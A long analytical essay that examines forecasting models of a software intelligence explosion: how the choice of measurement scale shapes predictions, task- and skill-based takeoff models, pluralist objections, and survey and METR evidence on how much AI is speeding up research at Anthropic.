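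The second forecaster prefers the logarithm of C and assumes that effort will always rise by 2 percent for each 1 percent rise in it. But as the logarithm grows, each further gain in efficiency raises it by a smaller percentage, so acceleration ends once efficiency has risen by another 65 percent. By the time efficiency is twelve times as high as now, the product has halved to 0.4. The two forecasters therefore disagree about whether there will be an explosion, even though they agree completely about the present.

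Cunningham and colleagues have evidence that one of their factors is roughly constant. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, over many orders of magnitude. If better algorithms act like extra compute, capability should keep responding to training efficiency as it has so far. But that response is constant only when capability is measured as the exponential of the index, as they do. Even then, the whole product is constant only if research effort also responds to capability at a constant rate on that scale, and they expect that rate to change as systems improve.

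Dropping capability and plotting research effort directly against training efficiency would avoid the choice between the two forecasters' scales. The forecaster would still have to extend the resulting curve. An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues shows how badly this could go wrong. The usual model is

capability = A × T,

where A is training efficiency and T is training compute. They compare it with an extreme alternative in which algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

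capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T.

If T stays at 100, increasing A from 1 to 10 and then to 100 raises capability from 100 to 1,000 and then to 10,000 in both models. Increasing A to 1,000 raises capability to 100,000 in the first model but leaves it at 10,000 in the second. Data from the first three points could not distinguish the models, but they would diverge in a software intelligence explosion, where the stock of chips is fixed.

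The second model may be too pessimistic, because compute was growing quickly when companies developed algorithms that need a lot of it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. This is plausible, but it depends on what researchers would discover, which can't be confirmed from the existing curve.

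Records of AI progress over time don't single out one curve either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a finite date. Three of the measures showed clear acceleration, which coincided with the arrival of reasoning models (systems that work through a problem in writing before they answer). The best fit was usually a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the first two to three times as steep as the second. But several curves that rise faster than a straight line also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

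Whether a curve is called linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's time horizons before fitting curves to them, so a straight line in its analysis means exponential growth in hours, and an exponential curve means double-exponential growth. Lewis also suspects that part of the acceleration comes from the tests. Many new benchmarks for mathematics and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, and they may separate these models more finely than older tests did.

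Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that growth had passed its steepest point by February. Later results count heavily against that curve, since METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. But Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a firm forecast of their own, and the same few years of data were indeed consistent with very different forecasts.

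Extending the relation between efficiency and research effort beyond the systems that researchers have tested therefore requires a reason from outside the data. One possible reason is that AI systems more capable than any today will keep turning gains in efficiency into proportional gains in research, which is very close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis. The equation no longer includes capability, but this reason for extending it relies on an assumption about capability. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill still write, in a note for METR, that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

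### Conclusions that survive a change of scale

Some predictions about an explosion are the same on many scales. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. If one measure has a finite-time singularity, meaning a date by which the quantity in the model exceeds every finite level, so does every similar measure.

In Solomonoff's speed explosion, computing speed becomes infinite after four years. The base-2 logarithm of speed becomes infinite on the same date, because each doubling of speed adds one point to it and there are infinitely many doublings within the four years.

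Faster-than-exponential growth, by contrast, can disappear when a measure is replaced by its logarithm. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure grows faster than any exponential but never reaches a singularity. Its logarithm grows only with the square of time, which is slower than exponential. Whether intelligence is growing "faster than exponentially" therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

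The scale can even determine whether capability is speeding up. Suppose again that C is the square of training efficiency, and that efficiency grows by 100 percent a year when it is 12.2 times its baseline and by 150 percent a year when it is 148 times its baseline. The growth of C rises from 300 to 525 percent a year, while the growth of its logarithm falls from about 28 to 18 percent. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues include a fourth term in their condition for acceleration in capability, as opposed to training efficiency. The term measures how the response of capability to efficiency changes as efficiency rises, and unlike the product of the other factors, it depends on the scale. They think it is close to zero on the scale they use.

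The singularity is the more robust prediction, but it is also harder to test. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, since some limit would stop the process first. Whether a model has a singularity also depends on its entire future course, because faster growth later can make up for slow growth now. Ord concludes that an elasticity above 1 over the observed range is some evidence for an explosion and an elasticity below 1 is some evidence against it, but that neither can settle the question without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

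Forecasters can avoid much of this difficulty by measuring progress in years. If AI made research run ten times as fast, a decade of progress at the human pace would take one year. This is true on every scale, because it depends only on when systems reach each level, not on the distance between levels. Ord notes that such a speed-up could be dangerous even if the curve kept its shape. Davidson and Houlden also measure progress in years in their main forecast, that more than three years of progress could take less than one. They still have to project where three years at the recent pace would have led, and a steady pace on one scale is not steady on another. But a three-year projection depends much less on the choice of scale than a prediction of unlimited growth does.

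### Scores that become infinite

A measure can also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening to the system. Ord compares two measures of how often an AI system makes mistakes. Reliability is the percentage of tasks it gets right, and failure time is the average time it works before making a mistake.

Suppose a system does one task an hour, and its reliability rises by two percentage points a month, from 90 percent to 100 percent.

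| Month | Reliability | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 hours |
| 2 | 94% | 17 hours |
| 3 | 96% | 25 hours |
| 4 | 98% | 50 hours |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

Failure time follows an exact hyperbola with a singularity in month five, while reliability rises in a straight line and stops at 100 percent. The two measures are not similar in Ord's sense, because failure time can grow without limit and reliability can't. The system has become perfect at one kind of task, which is useful but doesn't make it infinitely intelligent.

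Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, one that results from the choice of measurement. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at its outer boundary, the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity, unlike the one at the centre, disappears in other coordinates.

Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like failure time. An infinite time horizon would mean that a system could do computer work of the kinds in METR's tests, of any length, without failing. The system might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. Time horizon is also a poor candidate for the quantity that drives an explosion, because it measures how long a system can work, not how fast. An infinite value wouldn't necessarily shorten the time needed to build the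 next system.

Effective compute could have a similar limitation. Ord thinks that unlimited effective compute would solve many problems, but that current AI designs and training methods might still fail at some kinds of intellectual work. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. On tasks with no clear way to rate an answer, performance might level off however much compute a company uses. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same possibility by separating the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from broader ones.

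Effective compute and general intelligence would then be different measures, and a singularity in one would not imply a singularity in the other. The feedback loop could keep accelerating as long as AI systems remained good at improving software, even if they were still worse than people at other intellectual work. Good's ultraintelligent machine, by contrast, surpasses people at all intellectual work.

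## Models that divide research into tasks and skills

AI research involves writing code, choosing experiments, interpreting results and working with others. An AI system can be excellent at one of these tasks and poor at another, but a forecasting model with a single level of research ability can't represent the difference. Some forecasters therefore divide research into tasks or skills. If their models predict an intelligence explosion without assuming that all the parts improve together, their prediction doesn't depend on Good's claim that intelligence is one quantity.

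### Tasks in order of difficulty

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents an early model of this kind. It divides all cognitive work into tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and estimates the effective compute needed to train AI that could do a given share of them. Davidson's best guesses, assuming 2020 software, were 10^32 operations for 20 percent of the tasks and 10^36 for all of them. The model is now mostly of historical interest because Davidson expected training efficiency to double only every two and a half years, but later models borrowed its structure.

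The ratio between the two figures, 10,000, determines how steeply automation rises with effective compute. Davidson called it the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and thought it could be anywhere from about 10 to 100,000,000. The evidence was weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests a ratio of about 100,000. The comparison between brain size and IQ suggests only about 100. At the growth rates Davidson expected without any help from AI, a gap of 10,000 would take about eight years to cross, and a gap of 100 would take two or three.

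Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the world economy, uses the same gap. Once automation starts to rise in the model, the share of tasks AI can do increases linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. With Davidson's best guesses, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points to that share.

| Effective compute | Tasks AI can do | Research output if AI only matches people | Research output with unlimited AI labour |
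|---|---|---|---|
| 10^32 | 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 10^33 | 40% | 1.7 times | 4.6 times |
| 10^34 | 60% | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 10^35 | 80% | 5 times | 125 times |

The last two columns are new calculations from Davidson's formulas. If AI takes over a share x of research tasks and only matches human output on them, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − x). With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, Davidson's best guess for the multiplier is 1/(1 − x)^3. The table leaves out limits on experiments and uses the thresholds for the whole economy, although Davidson set slightly lower ones for research.

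The labour response θ rises between the first step and the last, from about 0.12 to 0.30 in the third column and from 0.37 to 0.90 in the fourth. Automating another part of the work therefore helps more when people have less of it left to do.

Once AI can do every task, this curve no longer affects research labour. Research labour then depends on how many copies a company can run, which Davidson made proportional to the quality of the software. θ is therefore 1 by assumption from the moment a software intelligence explosion could begin. Dividing research into tasks helps to predict when full automation will arrive, but in this model it can't show whether progress accelerates afterwards. *GATE* is even less informative about that, because its software improves with the money spent on research, so AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer.

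Both models also arrange all tasks along a single line. In *GATE*, each task has a number between 0 and 1, and a system that can do one task can do every task with a lower number. Davidson illustrates the idea with a map by Moravec, which shows abilities such as arithmetic, chess, driving and science as places at different heights, and AI as a rising tide with the same water level everywhere.

Davidson notes that the AI in the model could be many narrow systems working together, and that this probably fits the model better than one general system. But the same total of effective compute still has to bring each narrow system up to the level of its task, and one of the anchors for the size of the gap is IQ, a single scale of intelligence. Epoch AI lists the reduction of algorithmic progress to one dimension as a limitation of *GATE*.

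### Separate curves for coding and research taste

The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group behind *AI 2027* released in December 2025, treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Research taste is the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Better coding lets a company run experiments faster, until computing power becomes the limit. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it still helps when the company can't run more of them.

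Each of the two skills has its own curve, with effective compute as the input. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. The forecasters position this curve by extrapolating METR's time horizons and guessing how long a horizon would be enough to replace a company's entire coding staff. The result depends heavily on one parameter, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, changing this parameter could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

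The model assumes that AI's taste rises by a fixed number of human standard deviations with each tenfold increase in effective compute. The forecasters estimate that number from how quickly AI systems have moved through the human range on other measures. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.53. The forecasters have little evidence on whether this multiplier stays the same among the best human researchers, and none on whether it holds beyond the human range.

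This slope largely decides whether there is an explosion. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, better taste alone can accelerate software progress on fixed hardware when m is greater than β, the exponent for rising difficulty. Redwood Research's estimate of one standard deviation per tenfold increase in effective compute gives an m of 0.18, and the 3.8 standard deviations suggested by brain size give 0.70. METR considers values of β from 0.3 to 1, so taste alone could accelerate progress only with the second slope, and only if β is below 0.70. The conversion to m is rough because these standard deviations refer to different groups of people.

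In the AI Futures Model's simulations using one developer's parameters, taste alone causes acceleration in 38 percent of cases. In the median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the last.

METR's version reduces the model from 33 parameters to 8 and does not treat taste as a separate skill. The share of research tasks AI can do again follows an S-shaped curve, and human labour on the remaining tasks is the bottleneck. METR's equations then imply

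labour = human labour × (1 + (E ÷ E₅₀)^v),

where E is effective compute and E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks. METR calls v the automation velocity. When E is much larger than E₅₀, v is simply the labour response θ. METR's range for it, from what the note calls educated guesses, is about 0.24 to 0.67. At the fast end, effective compute has to rise 4.5-fold to take automation from 50 to 73 percent, and at the slow end 67-fold.

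METR also assumes that 1 percent more labour speeds up research by at most 0.35 percent. Even with the fastest automation, a 1 percent gain in software therefore speeds up research by no more than 0.23 percent, while rising difficulty slows it by at least 0.3 percent. On fixed hardware, progress would slow for every combination of values METR considers. The model still predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research by about 2032, because computing power and human staff keep growing in the model. To get an explosion on fixed hardware, a forecaster has to add something like the separate curve for taste.

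The AI Futures Model has separate curves for coding and research taste, so AI can become an excellent programmer years before it can choose good experiments. A single scale of research ability would not allow this. But a gain in effective compute always improves both skills, and the model correlates the two slopes across its simulations, so AI that improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly in taste as well. This is a mild version of the idea that intellectual abilities rise together.

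Taste may depend on experience more than on effective compute. Researchers learn which experiments are worthwhile by running them or reading about them, and what they learn goes out of date as the field moves on. A company with fixed hardware can run only a limited number of experiments, so more efficient training might not improve its AI's taste much.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues divide capabilities according to whether they feed back into AI research. Narrow capabilities help improve algorithms, while broad capabilities contribute to the rest of the economy. Training efficiency raises both, but only narrow capabilities raise training efficiency. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration therefore includes narrow capabilities but not broad ones.

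AI can get better at improving AI faster and faster while its progress at other work slows down. Suppose that each 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.2 percent, so the loop accelerates, but reduces the response of broad capabilities to further efficiency gains by 0.5 percent. The growth rate of broad capabilities then falls by 0.3 percent with each 1 percent gain in efficiency.

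Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while other practical work may require data that companies don't have. They expect a narrow acceleration to include other work that is easy to check, such as much of mathematics and programming. The acceleration could also spread further, because a system optimising only for benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

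This model drops the old premise's link between the ability to design AI and all other intellectual abilities, but it still treats narrow capability as one quantity. The numerical estimates don't separate narrow capability from other abilities, because Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single general score.

### Growth spurts

AI may also be better at some parts of AI research than at others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI helps to improve. The system's total compute is the sum of what the two processes use. If each uses 1 unit, the total is 2. If AI helps cut one process's use to a tenth, the total falls to 1.1, and further improvements to that process can save at most another 0.1.

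| Cost of the process AI improves | Total cost | Overall efficiency compared with the start | Gain in overall efficiency from a further 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

The shrinking gains in the last column weaken the feedback loop. Suppose a 1 percent rise in overall efficiency improves AI enough to speed up work on this process by 1.2 percent. Suppose also that each 1 percent improvement to the process makes the next one harder, which slows the work by 0.4 percent. At the start, a 1 percent improvement to the process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent, which speeds up the work by 0.6 percent. This is more than the 0.4 percent slowdown, so progress accelerates. By the time the cost of the process has halved, the speed-up only equals the slowdown, and the acceleration ends.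 When the cost has fallen to a tenth of its original level, the speed-up is 0.11 percent and progress is slowing.

Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It can be large if AI can improve most of the system. For example, if the processes AI improves account for 99 percent of the cost, overall efficiency can rise almost a hundredfold before the remaining 1 percent prevents further gains.

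A spurt of progress can also end because an algorithm reaches its limit. Code that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a trained system cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures.

What happens after a spurt depends on how AI's skills are related. If the gains also make AI good at improving the neglected process, a second spurt can begin before the first ends. If the skills are unrelated, the company may have to wait for human researchers to improve that process. In the equations, a growth spurt can occur without all research skills rising together, but a long, uninterrupted acceleration requires AI to become good at improving each bottleneck in turn.

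### The pluralist objections

Critics of the intelligence explosion rejected the single scale well before most of these models existed. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet adds that the environment is now the bottleneck and that most human intelligence is in civilisation rather than brains. He also points out, in a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, that no single human brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself. He expected intelligence to keep growing along with civilisation and AI, but only linearly.

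Some of this works well as an objection to Good's 1965 argument but less well against the recent models. Good imagined one machine designing a better one, while the recent models describe a very large workforce that can use everything civilisation has written down. If groups design things that no individual could, an intelligence explosion is more likely to come from such a workforce than from a single machine. The claim about the environment applies more directly to the recent models, since an AI company's environment includes its chips, but several of them already allow for a fixed chip supply. The prediction of linear progress depends on the choice of scale, as the example of Elo points and odds in chess shows.

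Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method is better than any other, averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky drew on an objection by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that the theorem concerns random problems, while the problems people care about are not random. He also wrote that human abilities would look almost supernatural to chimpanzees, and pointed out that Go programs had recently improved very fast without redesigning themselves.

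The comparison with chimpanzees supports the idea that some minds are more capable than others across a wide range of problems, but it doesn't show that the differences lie on one scale. The Go programs are evidence that a single skill can improve rapidly without general intelligence. They are not an example of the feedback loop, because their skill at Go couldn't help design better Go programs.

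In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) object to the single scale for a different reason. They call intelligence "high-dimensional and relational, not a single quantity", and argue that earlier intelligence explosions produced new kinds of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations. Writing and bureaucracy coordinated people over longer periods than any of them could plan for. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economic function of the system, which was more capable than the scribe.

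Evans and colleagues see the same pattern inside AI systems. Two of them, with other co-authors, had earlier found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B work through hard problems partly by simulating a debate among different viewpoints. When the researchers strengthened this behaviour, accuracy rose. Other models developed more of it when their training rewarded only correct answers. Evans and colleagues conclude that AI will advance through societies of agents and people that grow "like a city", and that the picture of one mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong.

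They write that the intelligence explosion has in a sense already begun, and they don't argue that AI progress will be slow. Their argument also supports one part of the case for a labour explosion, because better organisation of agents would raise Trammell's ceiling on how many copies can work usefully at once. But they give no growth rates and don't estimate how much research would gain from better organisation. Their account challenges the assumption that one number can describe a system's intelligence, but it doesn't show that AI research can't accelerate.

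### Several skills on one scale

A defender of the models can accept most of the pluralists' claims, because the feedback loop requires only skill at AI research. It doesn't matter whether poetry, chemistry and the ability to run a city belong on the same scale. Cunningham and colleagues say they need only a measurement of how much faster algorithms improve as capability rises, not a full theory of how AI and human researchers differ.

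This is a good reply to Chollet's claim that there is no general intelligence, but it works less well when the skills in question are all part of AI research. Coding, taste and the design of new architectures could be very different skills, and the loop requires all of them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad abilities beyond it. This applies within research too, where success at optimising code is weak evidence of skill at choosing experiments.

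The models assume that effective compute raises every skill research requires, which avoids treating intelligence as a single quantity. This assumption is weaker than Good's because the skills can start at different levels and improve at different speeds. Tests of each skill could also show that the curve relating it to effective compute is wrong. The assumption has some support, since larger training runs have usually improved many abilities at once.

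It can still fail when the gains come from better algorithms, since a new training method can raise efficiency tenfold for coding but only twofold for taste. If a company enters the tenfold gain into the AI Futures Model, with taste set to rise by 3.8 standard deviations per tenfold increase, the model predicts that taste will become 5 times as good. The correct input for taste is the twofold gain, which makes taste only 1.6 times as good. Such errors would add up over a software intelligence explosion.

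A model could avoid the shared scale by giving each skill its own efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues describe the mathematics for a different case, in which algorithms, data and several kinds of computing power all feed into one another. Growth accelerates when the dominant eigenvalue of the table of responses is greater than 1, a condition they take from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. This eigenvalue measures how strongly all the quantities together reinforce one another.

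The same mathematics can describe two research skills, P and Q:

- rate of change of P = P^0.6 × Q^0.5
- rate of change of Q = Q^0.6 × P^0.5

With these invented exponents, neither skill can cause an explosion alone. If Q stays fixed, P's percentage growth rate falls over time, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if the skills start out equal, they stay equal, and each grows at a rate of P^(0.6 + 0.5), or P^1.1. That exponent is greater than 1, so their percentage growth rate rises. If the exponent for the help each skill gives the other were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the total would be 0.9 and the percentage growth rate would fall.

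An explosion is therefore mathematically possible without a single quantity that raises itself, provided that different skills help one another enough. But modellers who drop the shared scale need four responses instead of one, including how much an improvement in taste speeds up the improvement of coding, and vice versa. The usual estimates of training efficiency can't provide these responses, because they give one figure for the whole system.

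## How much research output has risen as models improved

AI companies can now observe part of the labour response θ, because their researchers use each new model to build the next one. Measuring it requires data over time on how much research labour a company's people and models supply together, and on how much effective compute went into those models. The public evidence on both is indirect, and most of it comes from Anthropic.

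### Code, tasks, time and algorithms

People who report that AI speeds up research may be measuring code written, tasks completed, time saved or advances in algorithms. These can grow at very different rates, and only advances in algorithms raise training efficiency.

Code is the easiest research output to count. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, approved code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026, when the company's AI model Claude was writing over 80 percent of it. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

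METR (2026) published an estimate in July that researchers would probably be getting more than twice as much done if the new code were as useful as the old. But AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. Researchers may also be producing a lot of low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as normal code.

The share of tasks AI completes has also risen quickly. By August 2026, AI was doing 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

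The effect on total output could be modest. If AI does 26 percent of the work and people spend all their time on the rest, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35. The gain is larger if AI also speeds up the work people still do, and smaller if some of the 26 percent is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic cites it as work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so the fixes did not save anyone four years of work.

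In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. It tried to exclude extra work by asking only about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

Even a real fourfold productivity gain would not make algorithms improve four times as fast, because researchers still need computing power for experiments. In the system card (technical report) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic put its overall research speed-up "well short of" twofold. It estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate and guesses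 that a fivefold acceleration of research labour would be enough.

| Source of the estimate | Gain in research labour needed to double the pace of AI progress | Rise in pace from 1% more labour |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 3.5 times | 0.55% |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 0.43% |
| AI Futures Model | 8 times | 0.33% |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 0.19% |

The last column is a new calculation that assumes a constant response. A fourfold gain in labour would make progress 2.2 times as fast based on METR's estimate, but only 1.3 times as fast based on Anthropic's. Some of the difference may come from how a gain in labour is defined, since Redwood Research finds it unclear whether the employees meant that they worked four times as fast in every respect.

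### Self-reports and controlled trials

Controlled trials can test whether people who feel faster with AI actually work faster. In a 2025 trial, METR let experienced open-source developers use AI on a random selection of their tasks. The developers took 19 percent longer on those tasks, but afterwards believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

That trial used tools from early 2025, which are now out of date. METR (2026) ran a follow-up but found that its method no longer worked well. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably removed many of those who gain the most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. It concluded that developers had probably become faster since early 2025, but that its data were very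 weak evidence of how much.

Researchers can still use surveys when trials don't work, but respondents tend to overestimate their gains from AI, as the 2025 trial showed. In May, METR (2026) published a survey that asked technical workers separately about their speed and the value of what they produced. According to a summary by the website clawdbytes (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast in March 2026 but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. The gap between speed and value suggests that people spend part of the time they save on less important tasks. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate.

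METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a survey of how employees used the model gave little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. The fourfold figure from March came from a different poll, but it too relies on people's guesses about how they would have worked without AI and is best treated as a high estimate.

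### What one point on the index has to be worth

Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to check whether AI progress is already self-sustaining. Their condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to training efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

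One point on this index is a small difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. One point is also well within the measurement error. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

To convert points into effective compute, Cunningham and colleagues fitted a line to the scores of many models and the logarithm of their training compute. Scores rise by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so one point corresponds to about 17 percent more compute. They assume that better algorithms raise the score just as much as extra compute does.

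With their estimate of 1 for the return to research, the condition becomes

1 × response of research effort × 6.5 > 1,

so the response has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. (With compounding, it is the same 17 percent as the rise in compute.) If Anthropic's research productivity rose by that much when it switched from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the feedback loop would be strong enough to speed up progress without more staff or chips.

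The reported gain is below the threshold. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster, so Cunningham and colleagues assume no gain at that point. If productivity then quadrupled while the index rose by 16 points, it grew by an average of 9 percent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). It would have had to grow about twelvefold to reach the threshold.

The 9 percent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that employees overestimated their gains, and labour is only part of research effort. If labour counts for a third of it and experiments for the rest, quadrupling labour multiplies research effort by only 1.6, or 3 percent per point. The calculation also combines the fourfold gain that employees reported for Mythos Preview with the 16-point lead of a different model, Opus 4.8.

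The 15 percent threshold is even less certain. It ranges from about 7 to 42 percent, depending on which published estimate of growth in training efficiency is used. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

They and their co-authors also expect the gain per point to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 improved research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and such changes can't be seen in an average over 16 points. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, it would have grown by 6 percent per point at first and 19 percent at the end. The average would still be 9 percent, but the company would already have passed the threshold.

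Cunningham and colleagues suggest another route to the same quantity that doesn't depend on surveys. They treat a company's AI labour as

K × C^γ,

where K is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, C is their capability and γ measures how well capability substitutes for extra copies. Older research on trading training compute against running compute implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. The response of research effort is then γ multiplied by AI's share of research spending. To reach 0.15, the cost of running AI researchers would have to make up at least half of all research spending if γ is 0.3, and essentially all of it if γ is 0.15.

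That share is probably still small. But if spending follows the rapid growth in the computing power OpenAI uses to run coding systems, each new model will affect a larger part of the research.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

A company can also look for acceleration in its models' scores. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They concluded that since October 2025, Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the previous 18 months.

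The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index (AECI). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Adding recent unreleased internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

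The index can grow faster without AI doing research. By Epoch AI's measurements, growth in the best score nearly doubled around April 2024, when AI contributed little to research and companies were starting to develop reasoning models. METR's comparison period begins at about that time, so the new acceleration is in addition to the earlier one. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the new acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI.

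Outsiders can't check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers. METR has therefore seen figures for the quantity required for the equations, but the public has only a judgement based on them.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from the doubled pace to the labour behind it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

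- Software supplies only part of the growth in effective compute, and training compute supplies the rest. If software used to supply half, it has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If it supplied two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.
- Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
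- Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra suggests that the necessary gain may now be about tenfold.

Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which agrees with Cotra's result. The agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation, because people have overestimated such gains before and Cotra's result depends on uncertain assumptions at every step.

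A twelvefold gain would also not show that progress has become self-sustaining. It meets Cunningham and colleagues' threshold only if the index has risen by no more than about 16 points since early 2025, and Anthropic has kept improving its models since Opus 4.8. If its best internal models were now 30 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the labour gain would have tripled, but productivity would still have grown by 9 percent per point, so the feedback loop would be no stronger.

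Anthropic's staff and computing power have also been growing, whereas a software intelligence explosion has to continue on fixed hardware. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

### How much effective compute went into the models

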